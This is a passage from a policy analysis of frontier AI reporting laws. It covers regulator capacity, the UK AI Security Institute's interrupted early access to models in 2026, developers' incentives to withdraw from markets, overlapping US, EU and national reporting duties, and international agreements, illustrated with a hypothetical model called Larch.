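A government could use the same design for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign the evaluators and repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be difficult with only a few qualified evaluators, and any evaluator that already worked for a rival developer would have to decline the job. Repeating a test would also be harder than remeasuring smoke, because a model can give different answers to the same question. But the regulator could see whether an evaluator's results were consistently more favorable than its own.

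Using evaluators would make it feasible for the regulator to fully review every model. In the calculation above, repeating key tests takes 18 of the 30 specialist-weeks per review. If evaluators did that work, 24 full reviews would take the regulator 288 specialist-weeks instead of 720. If the regulator also repeated the tests itself for four models chosen at random, the total would be 360, or nine people, not counting the work of building new tests. However, the evaluators would recruit from the same small group of specialists as AISI and the developers, so the country as a whole would need nearly as many of them as before.

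## Whether a national law would cost a country access to models

A regulator with enough specialists still needs models to examine, and Jonathan Reynolds warns that Britain could lose access to them if it passes a law. He could mean access to released models or AISI's early access to unreleased ones. A developer can refuse early access without losing sales.

### How AISI lost early access and got it back

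In the summer of 2026, ministers were confident about AISI's access to models. In June, one told the House of Lords that AISI was among only a handful of organizations that had tested both Mythos and Fable before release, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A few weeks later, Kanishka Narayan said that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model, Sandle reported for Reuters.

Others were less confident after the American export controls in June. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned in the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain risked having its access cut off "at the whim of its partners". The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, ordered an urgent assessment of that risk, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе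 к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only and withheld it from AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. AISI wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model, so British companies had lost access too. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

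Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that was the policy, AISI was still able to test GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, perhaps because American officials had already finished testing it.

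The British government then lobbied to regain access. Narayan said that ministers had worked with the US government and the developers at the UN General Assembly and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles hosted AI companies, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. On 12 October, he announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google was withholding that model from the public worldwide over safety concerns.

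Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the first news of the reversal. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted almost six weeks. It is also unclear how much AISI lost access to, because ministers never confirmed, as The Indian Express notes, that the problem went beyond one model. Narayan didn't list all the models AISI had regained access to, but AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic did resume cooperation. When Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

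### Would a law have made a difference?

Britain had no frontier AI law in September, so declining to legislate wasn't enough to protect its access. That doesn't refute Reynolds, because a law could still have made things worse. Comparing Britain with the EU is more informative. Both lost Fable and Mythos when American export controls took the models off the market in June, although the EU already had binding duties for frontier developers and Britain had none. Mythos 5.1 was also unavailable to both, so Britain got no better treatment in either case for having no law.

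The way AISI regained its access supports the ministers' case better. Friendly relations and persistent lobbying restored it within weeks, and a public fight over a new law might have made Washington less willing to listen. AISI also had something to offer, since it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models.

A legal right of access, which the Commons committee wants, might help Britain against a US request to withhold a model, but not against a binding order. Suppose British law required Larch's developer to give AISI the model for 20 working days before selling it in Britain. If the White House asked the developer to keep Larch from AISI, the developer could reply that it would lose its British sales if it agreed. But if the US government issued a binding order, the developer would obey, because its offices and most of its computers are in the United States. Britain could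 respond only by banning the model, which would also cut off British businesses. A legal right might therefore have helped in September, when the White House made a request, but not in June.

Companies can also refuse to hand over information for their own reasons. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's unredacted report after the company had declined to provide one. Anthropic had said that publishing the details could speed up other developers. Byrne replied that this was no reason to withhold the details from a committee that would read them in private. Britain has no reporting law that would settle the disagreement.

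### Products that companies delayed or withdrew

Technology companies sometimes keep products out of a country because of its laws. So far, the laws they have blamed have mostly concerned privacy, competition or other subjects unrelated to catastrophic risk.

| Product | What the company did | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks in 2023 | Privacy |
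| Google's Bard chatbot in the EU | Google launched it in July 2023, two months after its wider international release | Privacy |
| The Meta AI assistant in the EU | Meta paused its plans in June 2024 and launched a limited version in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU | Apple launched it about five months later than in the United States | Competition |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta's 2024 license excluded people and companies based in the EU | Mainly privacy |
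| News on Facebook and Instagram in Canada | Meta removed it in August 2023 | A law requiring payment to publishers |
| Apple's strongest cloud encryption in Britain | Apple stopped offering it to new users in February 2025 | Surveillance |

The first four products arrived after weeks or months, once the company had changed something or concluded that it could comply. A reporting law might cause similar delays, but these would be much less serious than the permanent loss of access that would make a law "counterproductive".

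The companies' stated reasons also deserve some skepticism, because a company that wants a rule changed benefits from blaming it. Meta attributed its decision on Llama to the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment and told Axios that the problem was privacy law. But it planned to release the same models in Britain, whose privacy law was nearly identical. Countries without an AI law can also get products late. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 everywhere it offered ChatGPT except Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which all got it at the end of February 2025.

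Meta and Apple made the two clearest withdrawals because the legal demands on them were heavy. Canada wanted Meta to pay for news, which Meta considered of little commercial value. Britain had reportedly ordered Apple to make encrypted data accessible to the authorities, which could have weakened security for customers in other countries. Apple withdrew the encryption feature in Britain but kept selling iPhones there. A law requiring a copy of Larch's parameters might provoke a similar response, since a theft from a government office would harm the developer everywhere. A risk report is much less sensitive, particularly if the law protects trade secrets.

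In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave.

### How developers have responded to AI reporting laws

OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, as did Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Google signed despite warning that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the requirement for Model Reports. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty. The European experience is useful because these foreign companies could have left. However, the EU is a much larger market than Britain or Australia, and the Commission has only had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

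Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, and Meta described it afterward as a step toward balanced regulation. But California's law is weaker evidence about whether developers would withdraw their models from a country, because most of the leading developers have their head offices in the state. Withdrawing from California would have meant giving up their home market, where many of their largest customers are.

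Australia will be a better test for Britain, because it is a mid-sized market with few frontier developers of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic are open to compulsory incident reporting there, but no company can work out the cost of complying until there is a draft law. In June, campaigners for AI regulation told Australian officials that AI companies value access to the Australian market above all else, according to an email released by the country's industry department (DISR 2026). The campaigners were promoting a scheme about copyright and training data, and their claim is a guess about how companies would bargain.

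Some large companies, including OpenAI, have encouraged Britain to regulate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain is the best country to lead on global rules. Anthropic would find it hard to justify leaving Britain over a reporting duty like the one in its own draft bill for the US Congress. But a company that supports one version of a law may still reject the version Parliament passes.

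### What Larch's developer would give up by leaving

In 2025, critics similarly warned New York legislators that the RAISE Act might lead developers to withhold their models from the state. Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly, replied that companies would have no economic reason to do so. The numbers for Larch support his argument if the law requires only reports.

Suppose Larch's developer earns $10 billion a year, of which 4%, or $400 million, comes from a mid-sized country. After paying for the computing, sales and support needed to serve customers there, it keeps 30% of that revenue, or $120 million a year. It has already written a risk report for California or the EU. Adapting the report, answering officials' questions and paying local lawyers costs another $2 million a year. Leaving the country to avoid those costs would therefore leave the developer $118 million a year worse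 off.

The result depends on the size of both the developer and the country. The table shows what each developer would keep from each market, before subtracting the $2 million filing cost.

| | Developer earning $10 billion | Developer earning $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized market (4% of revenue) | $120 million | $6 million |
| Small market (0.4% of revenue) | $12 million | $0.6 million |

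Only the smaller developer in the smaller market would lose money by staying. A small country therefore has good reason to exempt developers with little revenue or to accept a foreign report unchanged, which would bring the filing cost close to zero.

This calculation does not cover AISI's early access. A developer's reasons to cooperate there are free expert help, its reputation and the goodwill of British officials. Anthropic had all these reasons in September and still withheld Mythos 5.1.

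### How stricter duties change the calculation

A law that let a regulator stop a release would cost the developer far more than one that required only a report. If Larch provides $60 million a year, half of what the developer keeps from the mid-sized country, and a regulator there delays its release by 60 days, the developer loses about $10 million. That is still much less than it would lose by leaving the country.

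To launch Larch everywhere on the same day, however, the developer would have to delay the release worldwide. On the same assumptions, Larch brings in $1.5 billion a year worldwide, so a 60-day delay would cost about $247 million, twice what the developer keeps from the whole country in a year. It would be cheaper to launch elsewhere first and release Larch in the country two months later. A power to stop a release would therefore probably delay the country's access to models, which can still do harm. During those two months, criminals abroad could use Larch to find weaknesses in the country's hospital networks, while the hospitals' security staff couldn't legally use it to find them first.

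Fines could also affect whether a developer stays. If the country copied the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue, the developer could face a fine of $300 million, or two and a half times the $120 million it keeps from the country each year. If it expected a 10% chance of the full fine each year, the expected cost would be $30 million, and it would stay. At 40%, the expected cost would be $120 million, and it would have no financial reason to stay. A developer might well fear those odds under a law that punished vague offenses such as inadequate candor. With California's maximum of $1 million per violation, a few mistakes would barely affect the decision. A country worried about losing access could instead set fines as a share of the developer's revenue in that country, though a large company might then treat them as a minor business expense.

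A company may also withhold its models from one country to discourage others from passing similar laws. If Larch's developer expected 20 governments to copy the law, each with its own form and tests, it might leave the first country even if leaving lost it money. Meta may have reasoned this way in Canada, because other governments were considering similar payments to publishers. This motive is less plausible for a report that California and the EU already require, because the precedent already exists.

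### Retaliation by the United States

The US government might punish a country for a law that developers could accept. In June 2025, President Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of a tax on digital services that fell mainly on American companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In September 2026, he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

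Tariffs could cost far more than compliance. If a country sells $80 billion of goods a year to the United States, raising tariffs on them by five percentage points would add $4 billion a year to their cost, assuming sales didn't fall. Even a 1% chance of that increase is an expected cost of $40 million a year, 20 times what Larch's developer would spend on filing.

However, avoiding regulation doesn't protect a country from tariffs, because an administration can cite either existing laws or missing ones to justify them. The US government partly justified new tariffs on Britain by citing Britain's lack of a law on goods made with forced labor, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports*.

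A country can weaken the complaint by applying the same thresholds to American, Chinese and domestic developers, and by requiring no more than an American state already does. This wouldn't fully protect the country, because the Trump administration also objects to state AI laws.

Washington could also ask developers again to stop sharing models with AISI, which would be much easier than imposing a tariff. Its September request needed no law or vote in Congress and cost American importers nothing. Reynolds's argument is more convincing if he means this kind of loss. The British government would then have to decide whether a report that every developer must file is worth more than tests that some developers allow. AISI's tests can reveal dangers the developer missed, but the United States or the developer can end them at any time. Narayan is willing to act without American agreement. In October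 he said that Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

### The United States, the EU and Chinese open-weight models

The United States has little reason to fear losing access, because the companies are based there. The equivalent risk is that developers would move abroad, but they would have to relocate thousands of staff and find new data centers and electricity. The US government could also use export controls to restrict the chips and models they took with them. The more serious American objection is that a law would slow developers down while their Chinese competitors caught up.

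A US federal law would also make it less risky for other countries to pass similar laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed a similar bill despite Trump's opposition, developers would probably have to prepare evidence about risks anyway, and American officials would find it harder to call a foreign reporting duty an attack on American companies.

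The EU has more bargaining power than any of its members would have alone. If it provided 20% of the developer's revenue, the developer would keep $600 million a year from it, five times as much as from the mid-sized country. The EU can therefore ask for expensive measures, such as outside evaluations and access to source code, before the developer would be better off leaving. Apple and Meta still delayed products there, so even a large market doesn't guarantee early releases.

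Neither a developer's threat to leave nor a government's threat to ban works well with Chinese open-weight models. If DeepSeek published a model's parameters and then refused to file a report in Britain, British companies could still download the model from a foreign website. Britain would keep access but wouldn't get the report. DeepSeek might earn almost nothing in Britain, so a ban would give it little reason to comply. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the parameters.

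A government could put the reporting duty on domestic companies, such as cloud providers, that offer a free model to their customers. These companies could test the model or pay an evaluator to test it, but they couldn't describe how the developer had trained it or what its staff had worried about. Some would decide that the model wasn't worth the cost and stop offering it. If a strict law delayed American models, British businesses might switch to Chinese ones, which are some months behind but can be downloaded immediately. The government would then know less about the models its businesses used than it did before the law.

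## How a national law would fit with foreign laws and international agreements

By the time Larch's developer releases the model in June 2027, it will have written about Larch's risks for California, New York and the EU. If another government passed a reporting law, it would mostly be asking for information the company had already written down. But the law would give that government a legal right to the information, including the confidential parts, which would otherwise go only to officials in California, New York and the EU.

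### What Larch's developer would owe four governments

The table is based on a hypothetical new national law that requires a full report two weeks before release and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. The EU rows are based on the code of practice.

| What the developer files | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Overlap or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: transparency report | The public, on the company's website | 21 June | Public, with redactions | One document satisfies both states |
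| California and New York: summary of internal-use risks | Each state's office | 15 June | Confidential | Same content, filed twice |
| New York: disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services | Before the company develops, deploys or operates Larch in the state | Company details, no safety findings | No counterpart in California |
| EU: notice of crossing the computing threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks | The Commission publishes a list of such models | No counterpart in either state |
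| EU: safety framework | AI Office | 14 June | Confidential and unredacted | Both states require a public version |
| EU: Model Report | AI Office | 21 June, or 12 July for the full version | Confidential, with a public summary where the risks call for one | Covers the same risks as the states' report in more detail |
| New law: full risk report | National regulator | 7 June | Confidential, with a public summary | Same content as the EU's report, due earlier |
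| All four: incident reports | Each regulator separately | New York and the new law, 72 hours; California, 15 days; EU, 2 to 15 days | Confidential | Different deadlines and definitions |

The California and New York laws overlap almost completely. Their requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Incident reports in both states must also include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists these items for New York in nearly the same words as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

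The EU's report is the longest, so a company that has written it has most of the material for the others. If the new law required the same content, it would add little writing, but companies would have less time because the report would be due two weeks before the EU's, or five weeks before if the AI Office had allowed a delay.

Different definitions of an incident are harder for a company to deal with than different deadlines, since it can meet every deadline by meeting the shortest. Suppose Larch breaks into a hospital's network but steals nothing and hurts nobody. The EU code would require a report if the breach was serious, but the narrower American definitions probably wouldn't. A law that covered all "misaligned behavior", as Australia plans, would require one. The company's lawyers would have to decide whether to report under each set of rules while its engineers were still working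 out what had happened. A new law could make this easier by requiring developers to send the national regulator a copy of any incident report they file elsewhere, in addition to reports on incidents that affect the country itself.

The laws conflict only when one government forbids a disclosure that another requires. If American officials tested Larch in a classified facility, the developer couldn't put the results in a report to Britain. A British law could accept a report that described what was missing and why, much as SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions.

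### Accepting, adding to and sharing reports

Under an equivalence rule, one government accepts a report that a developer wrote for another. California and New York already allow a narrow version of this. Each can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A developer that chooses this route in California must tell the state, and breaking the federal rule then counts as breaking state law. Neither state could use these clauses to accept a report written for the EU, because they cover only federal rules on incident reporting.

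A national law could copy California's method, but national courts would then sometimes have to decide whether a company had broken European law. It would be simpler to require Larch's developer to send the national regulator the same Model Report that it sends the AI Office, on the same day, and to make a false statement in it an offense under national law. The AI Act's confidentiality rules bind officials and others who help apply the act, so they shouldn't prevent a company from sharing its own report.

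To use foreign reports in place of national ones, ministers would need a legal power to list the foreign regimes they recognise and to remove any that became weaker. They would also have to trust that the other regime required the right information. A Chinese developer's filing in China would be a poor substitute for an EU report, because much of it concerns forbidden content. Ministers would also have to accept the other regime's timetable. If the national regulator relied on the EU report and received it on the EU's schedule, it would lose its two weeks of reading time before Larch's release.

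Developers could save a lot of money. Larch's developer would spend $40 million a year if 20 countries each required their own version at $2 million a year, the cost assumed earlier for one mid-sized country. It would spend $3.9 million if one country set the form and the other 19 each accepted a copy with a short supplement costing $100,000.

The supplement would cover what a foreign report leaves out. A country could ask when Larch will become available there, which safeguards will be switched on, whom to call in an emergency, and whether the developer tested the safeguards in the country's main languages. The last question matters because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language. Parliament would have to authorize the extra questions, and it could limit their number to keep the supplement from becoming a second report. This method requires less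 trust than full equivalence because the regulator can ask about anything the foreign report covers poorly. It also exposes fewer secrets, since most of the answers concern the product rather than how the company built it.

Regulators could also send reports to one another. SB 53 lets California officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The list doesn't include foreign governments, so if Larch caused a critical safety incident in an Australian hospital, the developer could report it to California on time and Australian officials might still hear nothing. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would let state attorneys general sign up to receive incident reports, but its reporting section doesn't mention foreign governments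 either.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that adequately protects it. A new national law would need to grant a matching power to send and receive reports, and to exempt those reports from freedom of information requests.

Sharing between regulators requires the most trust, because the regulator that sends a report loses control of it. The recipient might leak it or show it to a domestic competitor of the company that wrote it. The risk of a leak grows with each recipient. If 20 governments each had a 1% chance of leaking Larch's report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

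Governments can reduce this risk by sharing less. One government could send another a short alert that Larch gives substantial help with a named class of pathogen. The second country could then prepare its hospitals without learning which prompts produced the help. Officials who needed more detail could read the full report on a secure site without taking copies. The FRONTIER Act allows similar precautions for auditors, including limiting their note-taking and requiring them to review material on the company's premises.

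With a common template, each government would keep its own law but use the same form. Ministers would need only the power to set the form by regulation, and they wouldn't have to trust foreign officials to assess the completed reports well. The form could have a public part and a confidential annex for trade secrets and dangerous details, and each government would decide who may see the annex. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that standards can also set a comparable baseline for evaluations. A shared baseline matters more than the form's layout, because two developers can fill in the same box with results from tests of very different difficulty.

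An agreed international standard could affect what developers disclose in the United States without a new American law. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer could choose to incorporate very little, but it would have to disclose that publicly.

### What the international arrangements ask for

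The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organizations took part in the first round. The questions are about a company's general practices, so Larch's developer could complete the whole form without mentioning Larch. But governments and companies already know the questionnaire, so adding a section on individual models would be easier than negotiating a new form.

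The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. A country that ratifies the treaty must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. However, the reports the treaty requires are from governments, on how they have carried it out. The treaty also lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, and largely exempts national security and research on systems that aren't yet available for use. Ratifying it would give a government a reason to pass a reporting law, but wouldn't get the government a report on Larch.

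Britain chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes and includes the United States, the EU and France. A minister said in a published answer to the UK Parliament that AISI shares the latest information on models' capabilities and risks with its foreign counterparts, especially where national security is involved. The network is well placed to write common tests, but it cannot require anything from developers. An institute that receives information by agreement can usually share only what the company or government that supplied it allows.

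Signatories of France's Paris Call of 9 November 2026 agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Developers promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, and to consider a dedicated mechanism for cooperating on them. If they carry this out, officials in any country could compare Larch's published results with those of its rivals.

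Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The six countries that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but aren't on that list. The list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU already receives the fullest reports. A shared repository would be much more useful with the AI Office involved.

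Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit hosted by the UN and Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year to agree on a "principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent bodies to oversee it (Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that he wants comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, but not one set of rules for every country. His proposal is the closest to the common template. The UN includes the many countries that use frontier models but don't belong to the G7 or the G20, though getting all its members to agree on wording will probably be slow.

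Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact has four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, for example in science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

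The second guardrail outlines a reporting duty, and the third would let someone check the reports. But the text doesn't say who would receive a report, whether it would be due before release, or what would happen to a company that didn't send one. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards, which may answer some of these questions, before the G20 leaders meet in Florida later in December. Britain wants the G20 countries to sign the compact in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

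Both the United States and China would have to agree to the compact. According to a Politico analysis, summarized by the Greek news site Enikos, few people know what form it will take, and Britain is likely to begin private talks after the Florida summit rather than take a substantial step there. One senior figure familiar with the government's discussions suggested something close to a "coalition of the willing", in which the countries that agree go ahead without the rest. Such a coalition could agree on a template and share reports. But if the United States stayed out, American officials could still ask developers not to cooperate, as they did with AISI in September.

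In September 2026, by contrast, G20 members unanimously backed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines proposed by the United States. These call for sector-by-sector rules and advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally in Florida. A reporting duty could comply with the principles if an existing regulator ran it, but the new regulator that the Commons committee wants would not. Australia, a G20 member, announced a new AI regulator two months later despite the principles. This suggests that a Manchester Compact with equally soft wording wouldn't make governments pass reporting laws.

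### If Congress overrides the state laws

If a government relied on what developers publish under California's law instead of passing its own, its access to that information would depend on a state law that Congress could override.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. Reuters reports that Anthropic's draft bill would also override certain state laws, including California's.

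Foreign governments might lose little at first, since the FRONTIER Act would require a similar public report, with machine-readable summaries that would make models easier to compare. But the U.S. House text has an exception for models that a developer releases under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer could send the report to the Commerce Department and postpone publishing it until a wider release. SB 53 allows redactions but has no such exception. If Larch's developer first offered the model to a few approved American companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, a foreign government that relied on public filings could learn nothing about it for months.

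The change from state to federal rules could also leave a gap. Large developers would have a year after the act became law to publish a federal safety framework. If the state laws stopped applying immediately, no American law would require companies to publish one during that year. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

The argument within the United States is mostly about whether federal law should set a minimum or a maximum for state rules. Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). On the other side, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible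 Innovation said an earlier draft of federal AI legislation turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Under the revisions that Trahan outlined in November, state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would stay in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a law is more protective. The comparison is easy for incident deadlines, because the federal bill's 72 hours is stricter than California's 15 days. It is less clear for New York's office, which can add to what developers must report. A court might have to compare the state and federal laws duty by duty, and foreign governments couldn't be sure which filings would continue until it finished.

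Efforts to override state laws without Congress have made less progress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that several other steps required by the order had stalled by May 2026. But a state can weaken its own law under pressure. Colorado replaced its broader AI act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department.

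Other countries can protect themselves against changes in American law by writing equivalence rules that list what a report must contain, rather than naming an American law. Suppose a British law accepted "a report filed under SB 53" in place of a British one, and Congress overrode SB 53 in May 2027. Larch's developer could argue in June that it had nothing to send. If the British law instead accepted any foreign document with the required contents, the developer could send its federal report or, if there wasn't one, would have to write a report for Britain.

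### National law first or agreement first?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with national rules, which an international agency would later harmonize and monitor, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Building the nuclear system took decades, but he expects existing institutions to create pressure to close loopholes and align standards. Part of that pressure would come from denying advanced AI chips to countries without a certified system. Britain and Australia couldn't make that threat because they don't control the chip supply.

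There is some evidence from American states that a first law can become a model. New York rewrote its act to match California's within months, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. But the two states' laws still differ, even though the states were trying to align them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's 72-hour deadline as part of "another unique state standard". The EU legislated before either state, but neither copied its computing threshold, which is a tenth of theirs. Later legislators copy an earlier law when it suits them politically, so a country that goes first can't count on setting the standard.

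Differences between national laws also become harder to remove once governments have hired staff, companies have built reporting systems and courts have interpreted the wording. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that competing systems led by the G7 and by China could lead to separate standards. Countries could avoid some of this by reaching an agreement before they pass national laws. That agreement might include China, which a British or Australian law is unlikely to influence.

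Chan and Alden also warn that new international mechanisms could be hollow, and the agreements of 2026 support that concern. The Carolina Principles and the Paris Call were both agreed quickly, but the principles are non-binding and the call has no deadlines. Agreeing on who must report what, and by when, would probably take longer. According to the Politico analysis, Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown achieved on financial regulation as G20 chair after the 2008 crisis. But Brown was asking governments to strengthen their existing bank rules, and many G20 countries have no rules for frontier AI.

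An international agreement wouldn't remove the need for national laws either. It would bind the governments that signed it, but most of them would still have to pass a law before they could fine Larch's developer for failing to report. So countries are choosing how much to put into law before November 2027.

A rough comparison favors starting early. If Britain introduced a bill in spring 2027 and passed it in a year, the first compulsory reports could arrive in 2028, rather than in 2029 if it waited for the compact. At the 24 reports a year assumed earlier for a British regulator, the regulator would receive about 24 fewer reports if Britain waited. If the G20 then chose a different form and six developers each spent $2 million adapting to it, going first would have cost them $12 million in total. This is a small sum for them, and they wouldn't have to spend it if the G20 never agreed.

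The comparison assumes that Britain would change its form. Parliament could make that easier by leaving the template, the deadlines and the list of accepted foreign regimes to regulations, and requiring ministers to review them within six months of the Manchester summit. But ministers could then also weaken the duty under pressure from the US government or the companies, so Parliament might want a vote on any change.

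A small country with few specialists could pass a much shorter law that requires developers selling there to send its government whatever they send the EU's AI Office. If the EU later adopted a G20 template, the country would receive the new reports without changing its law.
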